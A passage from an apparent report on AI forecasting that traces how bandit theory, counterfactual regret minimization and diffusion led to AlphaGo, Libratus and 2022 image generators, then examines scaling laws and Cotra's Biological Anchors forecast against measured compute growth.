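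## Go, poker and image generation: breakthroughs that theory led

In Go, poker and image generation, theorists derived algorithms that ran on real computers from the start, unlike AIXI, which nobody could run as Hutter defined it. Each algorithm became a central part of a breakthrough seven to nine years later.

### The bandit problem

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround territory. Chess programs choose a move by looking several moves ahead and scoring the positions they reach, largely by adding up the values of the pieces. This worked badly in Go, because a player has about 250 legal moves per turn, against about 35 in chess, and the value of a stone depends on whether the group around it will survive. Many researchers concluded that no program could learn to score Go positions well.

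A program can avoid scoring positions by finishing the game many times with random moves and counting how often each side wins. This is a Monte Carlo method, which estimates a quantity by random sampling. Programmers had tried it on Go by the early 1990s. The difficulty was dividing a limited number of random games among the possible moves. Dividing them equally wastes most of them on bad moves, but a program that concentrates on whichever move did best early on may miss a better one.

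Statisticians call this dilemma the bandit problem, after "one-armed bandit", a nickname for the slot machine. A gambler faces several slot machines whose average payoffs are unknown, and can learn about a machine only by paying to play it. The gambler's regret is the expected loss from not playing the best machine every time. Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 that, under mild assumptions, regret must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of plays.

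Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, proved that a very simple rule keeps regret to logarithmic growth at every stage, for any payoffs between 0 and 1. The gambler plays each machine once, and from then on always picks the machine with the highest value of

*x̄ⱼ* + √(2 ln *n* / *nⱼ*)

Here *x̄ⱼ* is the average payoff so far from machine *j*, *nⱼ* is the number of times the gambler has played it, and *n* is the total number of plays. The square root is a bonus for uncertainty, and it shrinks as the gambler plays a machine more. The sum is an optimistic estimate of the machine's true average, so the rule is called UCB, for "upper confidence bound".

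Suppose a Go program is comparing two moves. Move A has won 70 of 100 random games, and move B has won 5 of 10. With *n* = 110, A scores 0.70 + 0.31 = 1.01 and B scores 0.50 + 0.97 = 1.47. The program tries B next, although A has the higher win rate. If B goes on winning half its games, its bonus falls, and the program returns to A after about 28 more tries. It will still try B occasionally, because ln *n* keeps growing while B's count stays the same.

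The rule wastes few plays in the long run. If one of two machines pays 0.2 more on average, the theorem implies that the gambler will play the worse one an average of at most about 1,850 times in the first 10,000 plays and 2,770 times in the first million.

The rule covered by the theorem was not the best in practice. In experiments by Auer and colleagues, a modified version did substantially better, although they could not prove a bound for it. A simpler method, which usually plays the best machine so far and sometimes a random one, almost always did best when they tuned it carefully to the problem.

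### From slot machines to Go

In 2006 Kocsis and Szepesvári, in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, applied the UCB rule to looking ahead. They treated every position the program had explored as a separate bandit problem, with the legal moves as its machines. A Go program that uses their method repeats four steps thousands of times:

1. Starting from the current position, it picks moves with the UCB rule, taking each player's side in turn, until it leaves the part of the game it has already explored.
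2. It plays random moves to the end of the game.
3. It adds the win or loss to the record of every explored move that led there.
4. It adds one new position to the explored part.

The explored positions form a branching tree, so the method became known as Monte Carlo tree search. The tree grows deepest along the moves that look best for both sides. Kocsis and Szepesvári pointed out that if a program can ignore half the moves at every step, looking ten steps ahead takes about a thousandth of the work it otherwise would, because the saving doubles with each step.

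They also offered a proof that the chance of picking a wrong move falls to zero as the number of simulated games grows. The difficulty was that a slot machine has a fixed average payoff, while a move's average drifts as the program learns to play the rest of the game better. (In 2019 Shah, Xie and Xu found the proof incomplete, and proved a similar result for a different bonus.)

This guarantee gave no reason to expect any feasible computer to play Go well. Kocsis and Szepesvári tested the method on random artificial games and a sailing problem, not on Go. In the artificial games, the number of simulations needed to reliably find the right move grew roughly as *B*^(*D*/2), where *B* is the number of moves per turn and *D* is the length of the game. For Go, with 250 moves per turn and a length of about 150 turns, that is around 10¹⁸⁰ simulations. Programmers had to try the method to find out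 that a few thousand simulations were enough for decent play.

Within months, a French Go program called MoGo was using the new rule. The French programmer Rémi Coulom had independently built a similar tree search with his own selection rule, and his program Crazy Stone won a tournament on the small 9-by-9 board in 2006. Computer Go would therefore probably have improved even without the bandit theorem, though perhaps more slowly.

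Outsiders noticed the change almost at once. In January 2007, The Economist described the "elegant twist" two Hungarian computer scientists had added to Monte Carlo methods, and reported that programs of this kind had come to dominate in the past few months. A month later, in *I wasn't sure it would ever happen*, Phil (2007) told readers of a statistics blog that the Hungarians' paper seemed worth a look, and one reader replied skeptically.

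Progress on the full board can be measured by the handicap, the number of free stones a professional gave the program at the start. In August 2008, MoGo beat a professional after receiving nine stones. By March 2013, Crazy Stone had beaten the former Japanese champion Yoshio Ishida after receiving four. On the small board, a program called Fuego beat Chou Chun-hsun, one of the world's top players, without a handicap in 2009.

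### What experts expected of Go

In 1997 the *New York Times* suggested that a computer might need a hundred years or more to beat people at Go, according to the blog post *Notch one more for computers*. In 2007 Feng-Hsiung Hsu, who had led the engineering of IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, wrote in IEEE Spectrum's *Cracking Go* that a machine at the level of the world champion "can be built within 10 years".

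Hsu's date was good, but his reasoning was wrong. He expected brute force to succeed, with hardware that could search up to 100 trillion positions a second, and doubted that Monte Carlo methods would matter much. A blog reply, *Can the Game of Go Be Cracked by Brute Force?*, described the better method, calling tree search with the UCB rule "obviously" the most promising direction. Hsu's better-known date was a lucky match, so it isn't good evidence that he foresaw the breakthrough.

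By 2014, people who worked on Go programs had become cautious again. The blog post *The Mystery of Go* (2014) quotes a May 2014 *Wired* report that asked Coulom when a machine would win without a handicap. "I think maybe ten years," he said, adding that he did not like to make predictions. *Wired*'s reporter thought even this might be too optimistic. A reader commenting on the post asked whether anyone had tried deep neural networks with reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward), but predicted that the approach would not match the best programs.

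That July, Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto (2014) wrote in *Go-bot, Go* that progress had slowed over the previous few years. They believed programs would "eventually" play as well as the human masters but gave no date. All three worked on game-playing programs, and their group had developed Fuego.

A straight line through the handicaps would have given a better forecast than the experts did. Programs gained five stones between August 2008 and March 2013, and at that rate they would have needed no handicap by about the end of 2016. But the experts had a sensible reason to expect a later date. They were extrapolating from tree search alone, and its progress had slowed, with the handicap still at four stones in May 2014.

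The best warning came in December 2014, when two groups published neural networks that had learned to predict expert Go moves. *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go* (Clark and Storkey, 2014) described a network that predicted 44% of moves correctly and consistently beat GNU Go, a traditional program. *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Maddison, Huang and colleagues, 2014) described one that predicted 55% correctly, about as many as a strong amateur could. This second network won 97% of its games against GNU Go, even though it picked moves without looking ahead.

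Larger networks in the experiments by Maddison and colleagues did much better:

| Layers | Filters per layer (a measure of width) | Expert moves predicted | Wins against GNU Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16 | 37.5% | 3.4% |
| 3 | 128 | 48.0% | 61.8% |
| 6 | 128 | 51.2% | 84.4% |
| 12 | 128 | 55.2% | 97.2% |

A 10-layer network did nearly as well on new positions (54.5%) as on those it had trained on (55%), which suggested that further improvement was possible. The 12-layer network won 47% of its games against a good tree-search program that ran 10,000 simulations per move. When Maddison and colleagues added tree search to their network, it beat the network alone in 87% of games. The paper appeared ten months before AlphaGo first beat a professional player, so its readers had time to revise a forecast that this would take ten years.

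### What theory contributed to AlphaGo

In October 2015 AlphaGo, a program from DeepMind, beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in a private match. No program had previously beaten a professional on the full-size board without a handicap. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) announced the result the following January in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, and wrote that people had thought it at least ten years away. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players of his generation, 4–1, according to a University of Alberta timeline. Schaeffer, whose 2014 forecast was "eventually", called AlphaGo "a huge leap forward" in Scientific American's *Computer Beats Go Champion for First Time*.

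AlphaGo kept the structure of Monte Carlo tree search. At each position it picks the move with the highest sum of an average result and a bonus, but the bonus is proportional to

*P* / (1 + *N*)

where *N* is the number of times the program has tried the move and *P* is the probability that a neural network, the policy network, gives it. Under the UCB rule, all untried moves look equally attractive. In AlphaGo, an untried move that the network rates at 40% gets a bonus forty times as large as one it rates at 1%, so the search spends little time on most of the 250 legal moves.

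A second network, the value network, estimates who will win from a position, which researchers had long believed was infeasible in Go. When trained on human games, the network memorized their outcomes, and its error was 0.37 on new games against 0.19 on the training games. Silver and colleagues fixed this by training it on 30 million positions, each from a different game that AlphaGo played against itself. The error was then 0.234 on new games and 0.226 on the training games. During play, AlphaGo averaged the network's estimate with the result of a fast simulated game, and it won at least 95% of games against versions that used only one of the two.

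The networks came from advances in deep learning since 2012, and no theorem had predicted that they would work on Go. Theory did contribute to their training, because the rule that improved the policy network through self-play was derived mathematically in 1992. The rule makes moves from won games more likely and moves from lost games less likely.

AlphaGo needed both tree search and deep networks. Tree search alone had stalled at the level of a strong amateur. AlphaGo's improved policy network, without search, won 85% of its games against Pachi, one of the better tree-search programs. The complete AlphaGo, on a single machine, won 494 of 495 games against other programs, and beat Crazy Stone in 77% of games even after giving it four free stones.

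Compute mattered less during play than one might expect. The version that beat Fan Hui ran on 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs, and it won 77% of its games against the single-machine version, which used 48 CPUs and 8 GPUs. AlphaGo evaluated thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had in its match with Kasparov, the opposite of what Hsu expected. But Silver and Hassabis (2016) acknowledged in *AlphaGo* that training required a great deal of compute.

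The lead time depends on which theorem one counts from. The match with Fan Hui came nine years after tree search, thirteen after the UCB rule, and thirty after the work of Lai and Robbins. Nine years is the most useful figure, because the earlier results were about slot machines and did not suggest an application to Go.

### Regret in poker

Shortly before the match with Lee Sedol, Discover's *Artificial Intelligence Just Mastered Go, But One Game Still Gives AI Trouble* predicted that computers would struggle for a while to win a World Series of Poker bracelet. Poker is difficult for a different reason from Go, because players can't see each other's cards. The value of a bet therefore depends on what the opponent thinks it means. A player who bets only with good cards is easy to beat, because opponents will fold, so a good strategy has to include bluffing with the right probability.

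In two-player poker, the usual goal is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing only their own. A player who uses an equilibrium strategy and alternates as dealer will not lose on average, whatever the opponent does. Finding an equilibrium takes a huge calculation because the right way to play a hand depends on how the player would have played all the other hands.

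One approach, regret matching, uses regret in a slightly different sense from the bandit problem. After each round, the player works out how much better or worse each alternative would have done and adds the difference to that action's running total. In the next round, the player picks each action with a probability proportional to its total, ignoring totals below zero. The economists Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell published this rule in 2000.

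Suppose a win in rock-paper-scissors is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, and a player's rock loses to paper. Paper would have done better by 1 and scissors by 2, so the player next chooses paper with probability 1/3 and scissors with probability 2/3. Suppose the player chooses scissors and loses to rock. Rock would have done better by 1 and paper by 2. Adding these to the earlier amounts gives totals of 1 for rock, 3 for paper and 2 for scissors, so the new probabilities are 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3. If both players continue like this, each player's choices, averaged over all rounds, approach one third for each move, which is the equilibrium.

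Poker has vastly more decisions than rock-paper-scissors, where each player makes only one. In *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (2007), Martin Zinkevich and colleagues at the University of Alberta showed how to handle each decision separately. Their algorithm, counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), keeps regret totals for every decision point, meaning every combination of a player's cards and the betting so far. It weights each regret by the probability that the deal and the opponent's choices would lead to that point if the player were trying to reach it.

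Suppose a player at one decision point currently folds half the time and calls half the time. Folding loses 1 chip and calling loses 0.4 on average, so the current mixture loses 0.7. Calling every time would be 0.3 better than the mixture, and folding every time would be 0.3 worse. If the deal and the opponent's play lead to this point 10% of the time, the algorithm adds 0.03 to the total for calling and subtracts 0.03 from the total for folding. It does this throughout the game, then repeats the process with the new probabilities.

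Zinkevich and colleagues proved that a player's average regret over the whole game after *T* repetitions is at most

Δ × *I* × √*A* / √*T*

where Δ is the range of possible payoffs, *I* the number of the player's decision points and *A* the largest number of actions at any of them. If this figure is at most *ε* for both players, their average strategies are within 2*ε* of an equilibrium. Because of the square root, a hundred times as many repetitions reduce the maximum error to a tenth.

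### From limit poker to Libratus

CFR worked on a large scale from the beginning. In the 2007 paper, Zinkevich and colleagues used it to solve simplified versions of Texas hold'em poker with up to 10¹² game states, about a hundred times more than earlier methods could handle. In 2008 Polaris, a program from the same university, narrowly beat a team of professionals at two-player limit hold'em, in which the rules fix the size of each bet.

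In January 2015 Michael Bowling and colleagues at Alberta reported in *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* that they had essentially solved the full two-player limit game, which has about 3 × 10¹⁷ states. A perfect opponent could win less than a thousandth of the basic bet per hand against their strategy, too little to be confident of being ahead after a lifetime of play.

The solution took 1,579 repetitions on 4,800 processor cores over 68 days. Taken literally, the 2007 bound would have required more than 10³⁰ repetitions. Bowling's group used a faster variant called CFR+, which resets negative totals to zero, but most of the gap arose because the bound covers the worst possible game. As with tree search, the theorem correctly implied that more computing would reduce the error, but it was useless for estimating how much would be enough. An outsider could have made a better estimate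 by plotting the size of the largest solved game over time, as Bowling and colleagues did.

No-limit poker, in which players can bet any amount they have, is far larger. The two-player version used in research has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points. In spring 2015 a program named Claudico, from Tuomas Sandholm's group at Carnegie Mellon University, played 80,000 hands against four professionals and lost by about 0.09 big blinds per hand. (The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand.)

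In January 2017 the same group's next program, Libratus, won by 0.147 big blinds per hand over 120,000 hands. Betting sites had reportedly made it a four-to-one underdog, which implies about a 20% chance of winning. Of its three main parts, one used a form of CFR to solve a simplified version of the game in advance, another recalculated the later part of each hand in more detail during play, and the third worked overnight to fill in gaps that the professionals' bets had exposed.

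Theory contributed more directly to poker than to Go, since Libratus used no deep neural network, though it did need a supercomputer and millions of processor-hours. CFR preceded the limit poker result by seven years and Libratus by nine. In between, published results showed the algorithm handling larger and larger games, but someone who followed only the matches against professionals would have seen Claudico lose twenty months before Libratus won.

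The theorem covers only two-player games in which one side wins what the other loses. With six players, CFR is not guaranteed to find an equilibrium, and an equilibrium strategy no longer protects a player from losing. Pluribus used CFR anyway and beat professionals at six-player no-limit hold'em in 2019. As with large neural networks, the lack of a guarantee was poor evidence that a method would fail.

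### Learning to remove noise

An image generator has to produce new pictures that resemble its training examples without copying them. Teaching a network to do this in one step is hard, so diffusion models divide the job into hundreds of small steps by first destroying pictures and then learning to reverse the damage.

The destruction requires no learning. At each step *t*, the program shrinks every pixel value *x* slightly and adds a little random noise:

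*xₜ* = √(1 − *βₜ*) × *xₜ₋₁* + √*βₜ* × noise

Here *βₜ* is a small number, and the noise comes from a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If a pixel has a brightness of 0.8 on a scale from −1 to 1, and *β* is 0.02, one step reduces the brightness to 0.79 and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.14, so the picture is still recognizable. In one common version with 1,000 steps, about 0.6% of the original value remains at the end, so the picture is practically pure noise.

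To train the network, the program takes a picture, adds a known amount of noise and adjusts the network to predict that noise with as little squared error as possible. To make a new picture, the program starts with random noise, removes a little of the noise the network predicts, adds back a smaller amount of fresh noise, and repeats. Because each step is small, the program never has to make a large correction based on a single prediction.

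Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues introduced the method in *Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics* (2015), drawing on the physics of diffusion, the process by which a drop of ink spreads through water until no trace of its shape remains. If diffusion is divided into small enough steps, each step backward has the same mathematical form as a step forward, a small shift plus bell-curve noise. A network then only needs to learn the size and direction of the shifts, and sometimes the amount of noise.

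They also needed a way to measure how well the network was doing. Ideally, training would maximize the probability *p*(*x₀*) that the network gives to real pictures, but calculating it means adding up every path by which noise could turn into a given picture. Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues adapted a technique that physicists use for systems away from equilibrium, and rewrote the probability as an average over paths in the easy direction, from picture to noise:

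*p*(*x₀*) = average of [ *p*(*x_T*) × product over all steps of *p*(*xₜ₋₁* | *xₜ*) / *q*(*xₜ* | *xₜ₋₁*) ]

Here *q* is the known probability of a step toward noise, *p* is the network's probability for the step back, and *x_T* is the final noise. Taking logarithms gives a lower limit on log *p*(*x₀*) that has a separate term for each step. A program can therefore train the network on one randomly chosen step at a time.

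### From the physics paper to the image generators of 2022

The 2015 method of Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues could generate handwritten digits, textures and small, blurry photographs, but the results were not impressive. Most researchers were more interested in generative adversarial networks (GANs), introduced a year earlier, in which one network makes pictures and another is trained to tell them from real ones. Diffusion attracted little attention for about four years, so an outsider who took the paper as a sign of an approaching breakthrough would have seen almost nothing in that time to confirm it.

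Evidence began to appear in 2019, when Yang Song and Stefano Ermon at Stanford reached a closely related method through different mathematics. It scored 25.3 on CIFAR-10, the set of small images that Zhang and colleagues had used in their random-label experiment. The score measures how far the statistics of generated pictures are from those of real ones, so lower is better. In June 2020 Jonathan Ho, Ajay Jain and Pieter Abbeel at Berkeley reached 3.17, close to the scores of the best GANs, in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*.

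Ho and colleagues got their result partly by departing from the theory, which gives each step's term a particular weight in training. Dropping those weights improved their score from 13.51 to 3.17 (lower is better), although training then no longer maximized the bound that Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues had derived. Ho and colleagues also used a better network than the one from 2015.

Progress was fast after that. In 2021 *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, by Prafulla Dhariwal and Alex Nichol at OpenAI, reported results on larger and more varied pictures. In 2022 companies introduced systems that turned a written description into a detailed picture. OpenAI announced DALL·E 2 in April and Google announced Imagen in May. Stable Diffusion, which anyone could download and run on a good home computer, followed in August.

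The 2022 systems came seven years after the physics paper, but only two years after diffusion became competitive. An outsider could have noticed the results of 2020 and 2021, and the title of the 2021 paper alone made its claim clear. Predicting the 2022 systems also required knowing that networks were getting better at connecting text with pictures, and that researchers were collecting hundreds of millions of captioned images from the web.

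Diffusion may not have been necessary for the breakthrough. In June 2022 Google presented Parti, which produced pictures piece by piece, much as a language model produces text. On a standard test of generating pictures from captions, it scored 7.23, almost the same as Imagen's 7.27. Without the 2015 paper, good image generators might have arrived at about the same time using another method, though they would probably have been slower or more expensive to run.

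### Why a working algorithm was not enough

These three theories were better early signs of breakthroughs than AIXI or the universal approximation theorem because people could run the resulting algorithms and watch them improve on smaller versions of the final task.

| Breakthrough | Algorithm derived from theory | Demonstration on the way | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo beats a professional, October 2015 | Tree search with the UCB rule, 2006 | Win on the small board, 2009 | 9 years |
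| Two-player limit poker, January 2015 | CFR, December 2007 | Polaris beats professionals, 2008 | 7 years |
| Libratus beats professionals, January 2017 | CFR, December 2007 | Limit poker solved, 2015 | 9 years |
| Image generators, 2022 | Diffusion, 2015 | Near the best GANs on small images, 2020 | 7 years |

But a runnable algorithm with a good theory behind it does not always lead to a breakthrough. For example, MC-AIXI-CTW, the approximation of AIXI, did not lead to one. In 2010 it would have been hard to justify having more confidence in tree search than in MC-AIXI-CTW, except that tree search had already improved for four years on a task people cared about.

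A forecaster could have followed that improvement without reading the theorems. But in Go and poker, the theorems gave a reason to expect it to continue, because they linked more computing to fewer errors, and computing was getting cheaper every year. The forecaster would still have needed measurements to judge the pace, and in Go even those pointed to a slowdown until neural networks changed the method. The diffusion paper offered no comparable guarantee about picture quality, and its early results gave outsiders little reason to expect that diffusion would become one of the most popular AI technologies of 2022.

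## Scaling laws and the Biological Anchors forecast

An outsider could plot the trends in Go handicaps and in the size of solved poker games, but each trend covered a single game. Scaling laws, the smooth curves that relate a network's error to its size, data and compute, apply to many kinds of task. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra used them in a forecast of when AI would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

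### How researchers found the curve

In a power law, multiplying one quantity by ten always multiplies another by the same factor, whatever the starting point. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, looked for this pattern in translation, language modeling, image classification and speech recognition. They trained networks on larger and larger portions of the same data, which took about 50 years' worth of time on graphics chips. In all four fields, the error followed

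error = *a* × *m*^(−*b*)

where *m* is the number of training examples and *a* and *b* are constants that depend on the task.

Theorists had already predicted power laws, usually with *b* equal to 0.5 or 1, but the measured values were between 0.07 and 0.35. Ten times the data reduces the error by 68% if *b* is 0.5, but by only 26% if *b* is 0.128, the value for translation. The power-law form was correct, but forecasts based on the predicted values of *b* would have greatly overestimated the progress engineers made.

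Better network designs lowered the whole curve without making it steeper. In machine translation, a design that cut error by 10% therefore helped as much as training on about 2.3 times as much data. Hestness and colleagues noted that new designs often depend on "unreliable epiphany", while data and computing are easier to control.

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI studied language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. They measured the loss, the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token (a word or part of a word) that actually came next. When compute *C* was divided well between model size and data, the loss was proportional to *C*^(−0.05). Ten times the compute therefore reduces the loss by 11%, and halving the loss takes about a million times the compute. The network's shape, such as its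 number of layers, made little difference.

Kaplan and colleagues also recommended that developers with ten times the compute train a model about 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times as much text. Developers followed this approach. OpenAI, for example, trained GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens.

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) showed that this advice was wrong. They trained more than 400 models and found that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. They attributed the earlier error partly to Kaplan's group using the same training schedule for every model, which made short runs look less effective than they could be. To test their result, they trained Chinchilla with the same compute as an earlier DeepMind model, Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times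 as much text. Chinchilla scored over seven percentage points higher on a broad test of exam questions. For two years, developers had relied on a scaling law that correctly predicted smooth improvement but led them to divide compute poorly between model size and data.

### What ten times the compute achieves

Hoffmann and colleagues described the loss with this formula:

loss = *E* + *A*/*N*^*α* + *B*/*D*^*β*

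Here *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the lowest loss any model can reach, because even a perfect predictor can't know exactly what someone will write next. The other two terms are the loss added by having too small a model and too little data.

*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) re-estimated the constants as *E* = 1.8172, *A* = 482.01, *α* = 0.3478, *B* = 2,085.43 and *β* = 0.3658. Chinchilla has *N* = 70 billion parameters and *D* = 1.4 trillion training tokens. Training compute is roughly proportional to *N* × *D*, so multiplying both by √10, or about 3.16, takes roughly ten times the compute.

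| | Floor | Size term | Data term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 1.817 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 |
| Ten times the compute | 1.817 | 0.055 | 0.049 | 1.92 |

The total loss falls by less than 3%, but the part that a developer can reduce falls by a third. The geometric average probability that the model assigns to the correct next token rises from 13.9% to 14.6%, and at the loss floor it would be 16.2%. This small change can be stated very precisely, but it is very hard to interpret.

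The constants are also less certain than the smooth curves suggest. Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed Hoffmann's data from a published graph and found that the original formula didn't fit the data. It implied an optimal ratio of about 70 training tokens per parameter, although Hoffmann's group had used 20 for Chinchilla. Margins of error as narrow as those stated would have required some 600,000 training runs. The main causes of these problems were rounding and a fitting program that had stopped too early. Correcting the constants raised the estimated floor on loss from 1.69 to 1.82 and reduced the estimated gap between Chinchilla's loss and that floor by about a third.

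### Who doubted that scale would be enough

When OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper in May 2020, most researchers found it disappointing, according to *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, an essay written two years later. The model was more than 100 times larger than GPT-2, and critics thought the increase in size was a huge waste for moderate gains on standard tests. Within six months, the paper had won a major award and samples of the model's writing had impressed many people.

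The essay's writer believed in scaling early and may exaggerate how few others did. But the surveys fit the account, since AI researchers' forecast for when machines could do all tasks moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022. The doubters also had reasonable arguments. The power law implies rapidly diminishing returns, and Kaplan and colleagues admitted they did not yet know whether a lower loss would make models better at useful tasks.

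Someone who believed in the scaling curves could still be wrong about other things. In 2022 the same writer correctly expected image generation to spread to video, but wrongly predicted that the largest companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to their models. ChatGPT came out later that year, and its popularity pushed those companies to release their own models.

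### From error to abilities

Kaplan and colleagues warned that smooth improvement in the loss could hide sudden changes in what a model can do. They compared it to economic growth, which can be steady for decades without showing which technologies will produce it.

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues collected many tasks on which small models did little better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. They called these abilities "emergent" and argued that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from smaller models. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jumps came mostly from how researchers scored the answers. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, many of the jumps became smooth curves.

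This can happen when a problem takes many steps and the answer counts only if every step is right. If there are ten steps, a model that gets each step right half the time solves 0.1% of such problems. At 70% per step it solves 3%, at 90% it solves 35%, and at 98% it solves 82%. Accuracy per step improves steadily, but the share of problems solved stays near zero for a long time and then rises quickly.

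Schaeffer's argument convincingly explains many jumps, but it helps forecasters less than it seems to. People who use a model usually need the whole answer to be right, so the sudden rise in solved problems is real for them. To predict that rise, someone must already have identified the right steps and measured them on small models. The prediction also holds only if people keep using the models in the same way. Step-by-step prompting, for example, improved the models' addition by an amount that no curve of loss against compute would have predicted.

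### The laws in 2026

Kaplan and colleagues knew that their formulas would eventually contradict each other. Their method for compute-efficient training added data so slowly that the predicted loss would at some point be lower than that amount of data allowed. They calculated that this would happen at about 9 × 10²³ operations, give or take a factor of ten, and conjectured that language models of this type might reach their best possible performance there. Chinchilla used about 6 × 10²³. By 2025 the largest training runs had used more than a hundred times as much, and models were still improving. The contradiction came from the faulty advice to add data so slowly.

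Hoffmann's rule has lasted longer than the one it replaced. Scott Alexander wrote in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026) that the scaling laws "have mostly held". *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey from October, still uses them to explain the field's growth, and notes that each doubling of model size or data lowers the loss by only a few percent. Many developers now train small models on far more text than Hoffmann's rule recommends, because small models are cheaper to run. This is consistent with the rule, which minimizes only the cost of training.

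However, the loss has become a less complete guide because reasoning models also improve through further training and by working longer on each answer. The cause of the original pattern is still unclear, according to *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025), so no one can derive from theory where the pattern will end.

### How Biological Anchors works

To get from scaling laws to a date, a forecaster needs to know how much compute advanced AI would need. Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, proposed using the human brain as a guide. She announced her report, usually known as Biological Anchors, in *Draft report on AI timelines* in 2020 and warned that its numbers were "very much in flux". The report forecasts "transformative AI", meaning a model that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Many readers treat this as roughly equivalent to human-level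 AI.

The method has two halves. The first estimates the compute needed to train such a model with the algorithms of 2020. The second estimates when someone will be able to afford it, given better algorithms, cheaper chips and larger budgets. For the first half, Cotra used six "anchors", which Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, summarized in 2022:

| Anchor | What it assumes training requires | Median estimate (operations) | Weight |
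|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | What a brain computes from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network with feedback within seconds or minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | A brain-speed model with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same network with feedback after hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
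| Neural network, long horizon | The same network with feedback after weeks to decades | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | What all nervous systems have computed since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

Cotra kept the last 10% for the possibility that all six were much too low.

Cotra gave most of the weight to the three neural network anchors. For these, she estimated how many operations a brain performs per second and assumed the model would have as many parameters as a network running at that speed typically has. She used a scaling law to estimate how many training examples that many parameters would require, then multiplied that number by the "horizon", roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. The horizon is very short for predicting the next word, but could be months for learning long-term planning. Cotra considered it her largest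 source of uncertainty, since it could be anything from a second to about 30 years.

For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ creatures with neurons were alive at any given time and that the average one computed about as much as a nematode, a tiny worm.

For the second half, Cotra assumed that the price of computing would halve about every 2.5 years and that spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the largest country's GDP. She also assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute needed every two to three years. Combining the two halves gave about an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) restated the median as roughly 2050, but by then she had moved her own estimate to 2040.

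### How fast effective compute grew

Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If algorithms become three times as efficient, a developer with the same chips has three times as much effective compute. The time needed to close a gap of twelve orders of magnitude, a factor of 10¹², is

years = 12 / log₁₀(*g*)

where *g* is the growth factor per year. Twelve is about right for Cotra's forecast, because training GPT-3 took about 10²³ operations and her middle estimates were near 10³⁵.

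Cotra's assumptions about prices and spending imply annual growth factors of 1.32 and 1.41, and Alexander puts her figure for algorithms at 1.3. Multiplied together, these imply that effective compute would grow by a factor of about 2.43 a year. In 2025 John Crox compared the forecast with measurements by Epoch AI and found that effective compute had grown by a factor of about 10.7 a year. Physical compute had grown by a factor of 3.6 a year, and algorithmic efficiency had tripled each year, a 200% improvement compared with the 30% Cotra had assumed.

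| Assumption | Growth per year | Years to close the gap | Counting from 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's trends | 2.43 | 31 | 2051 |
| The figure Alexander gives for Cotra | 3.6 | 22 | 2042 |
| Cotra's trends with only the algorithms corrected | 5.6 | 16 | 2036 |
| Everything corrected | 10.7 | 12 | 2032 |

Astral Codex Ten gives Cotra's expected growth as 3.6 times a year, but this is probably a mistake, because it gives the same figure for the actual growth of physical compute. The lower figure fits her median forecast of about 2050 much better.

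Alexander blames the forecast's error mostly on algorithms. On these figures, algorithms account for a little over half of the gap between the two growth rates. The rest comes from physical compute, partly because companies trained their models for longer, a factor Cotra had left out. The comparison is slightly unfair to her, since she expected spending to rise quickly before 2025 and intended the slower rate for the years after that.

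### Where the 30% came from

Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. She relied mainly on a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest, had fallen 44-fold in seven years. It had halved every 16 months, an improvement of 68% a year. Cotra used a lower rate because researchers can aim directly at a benchmark like ImageNet but cannot yet do so with transformative AI. If she had used the 68% rate, the gap would have closed in about 24 years instead of 31.

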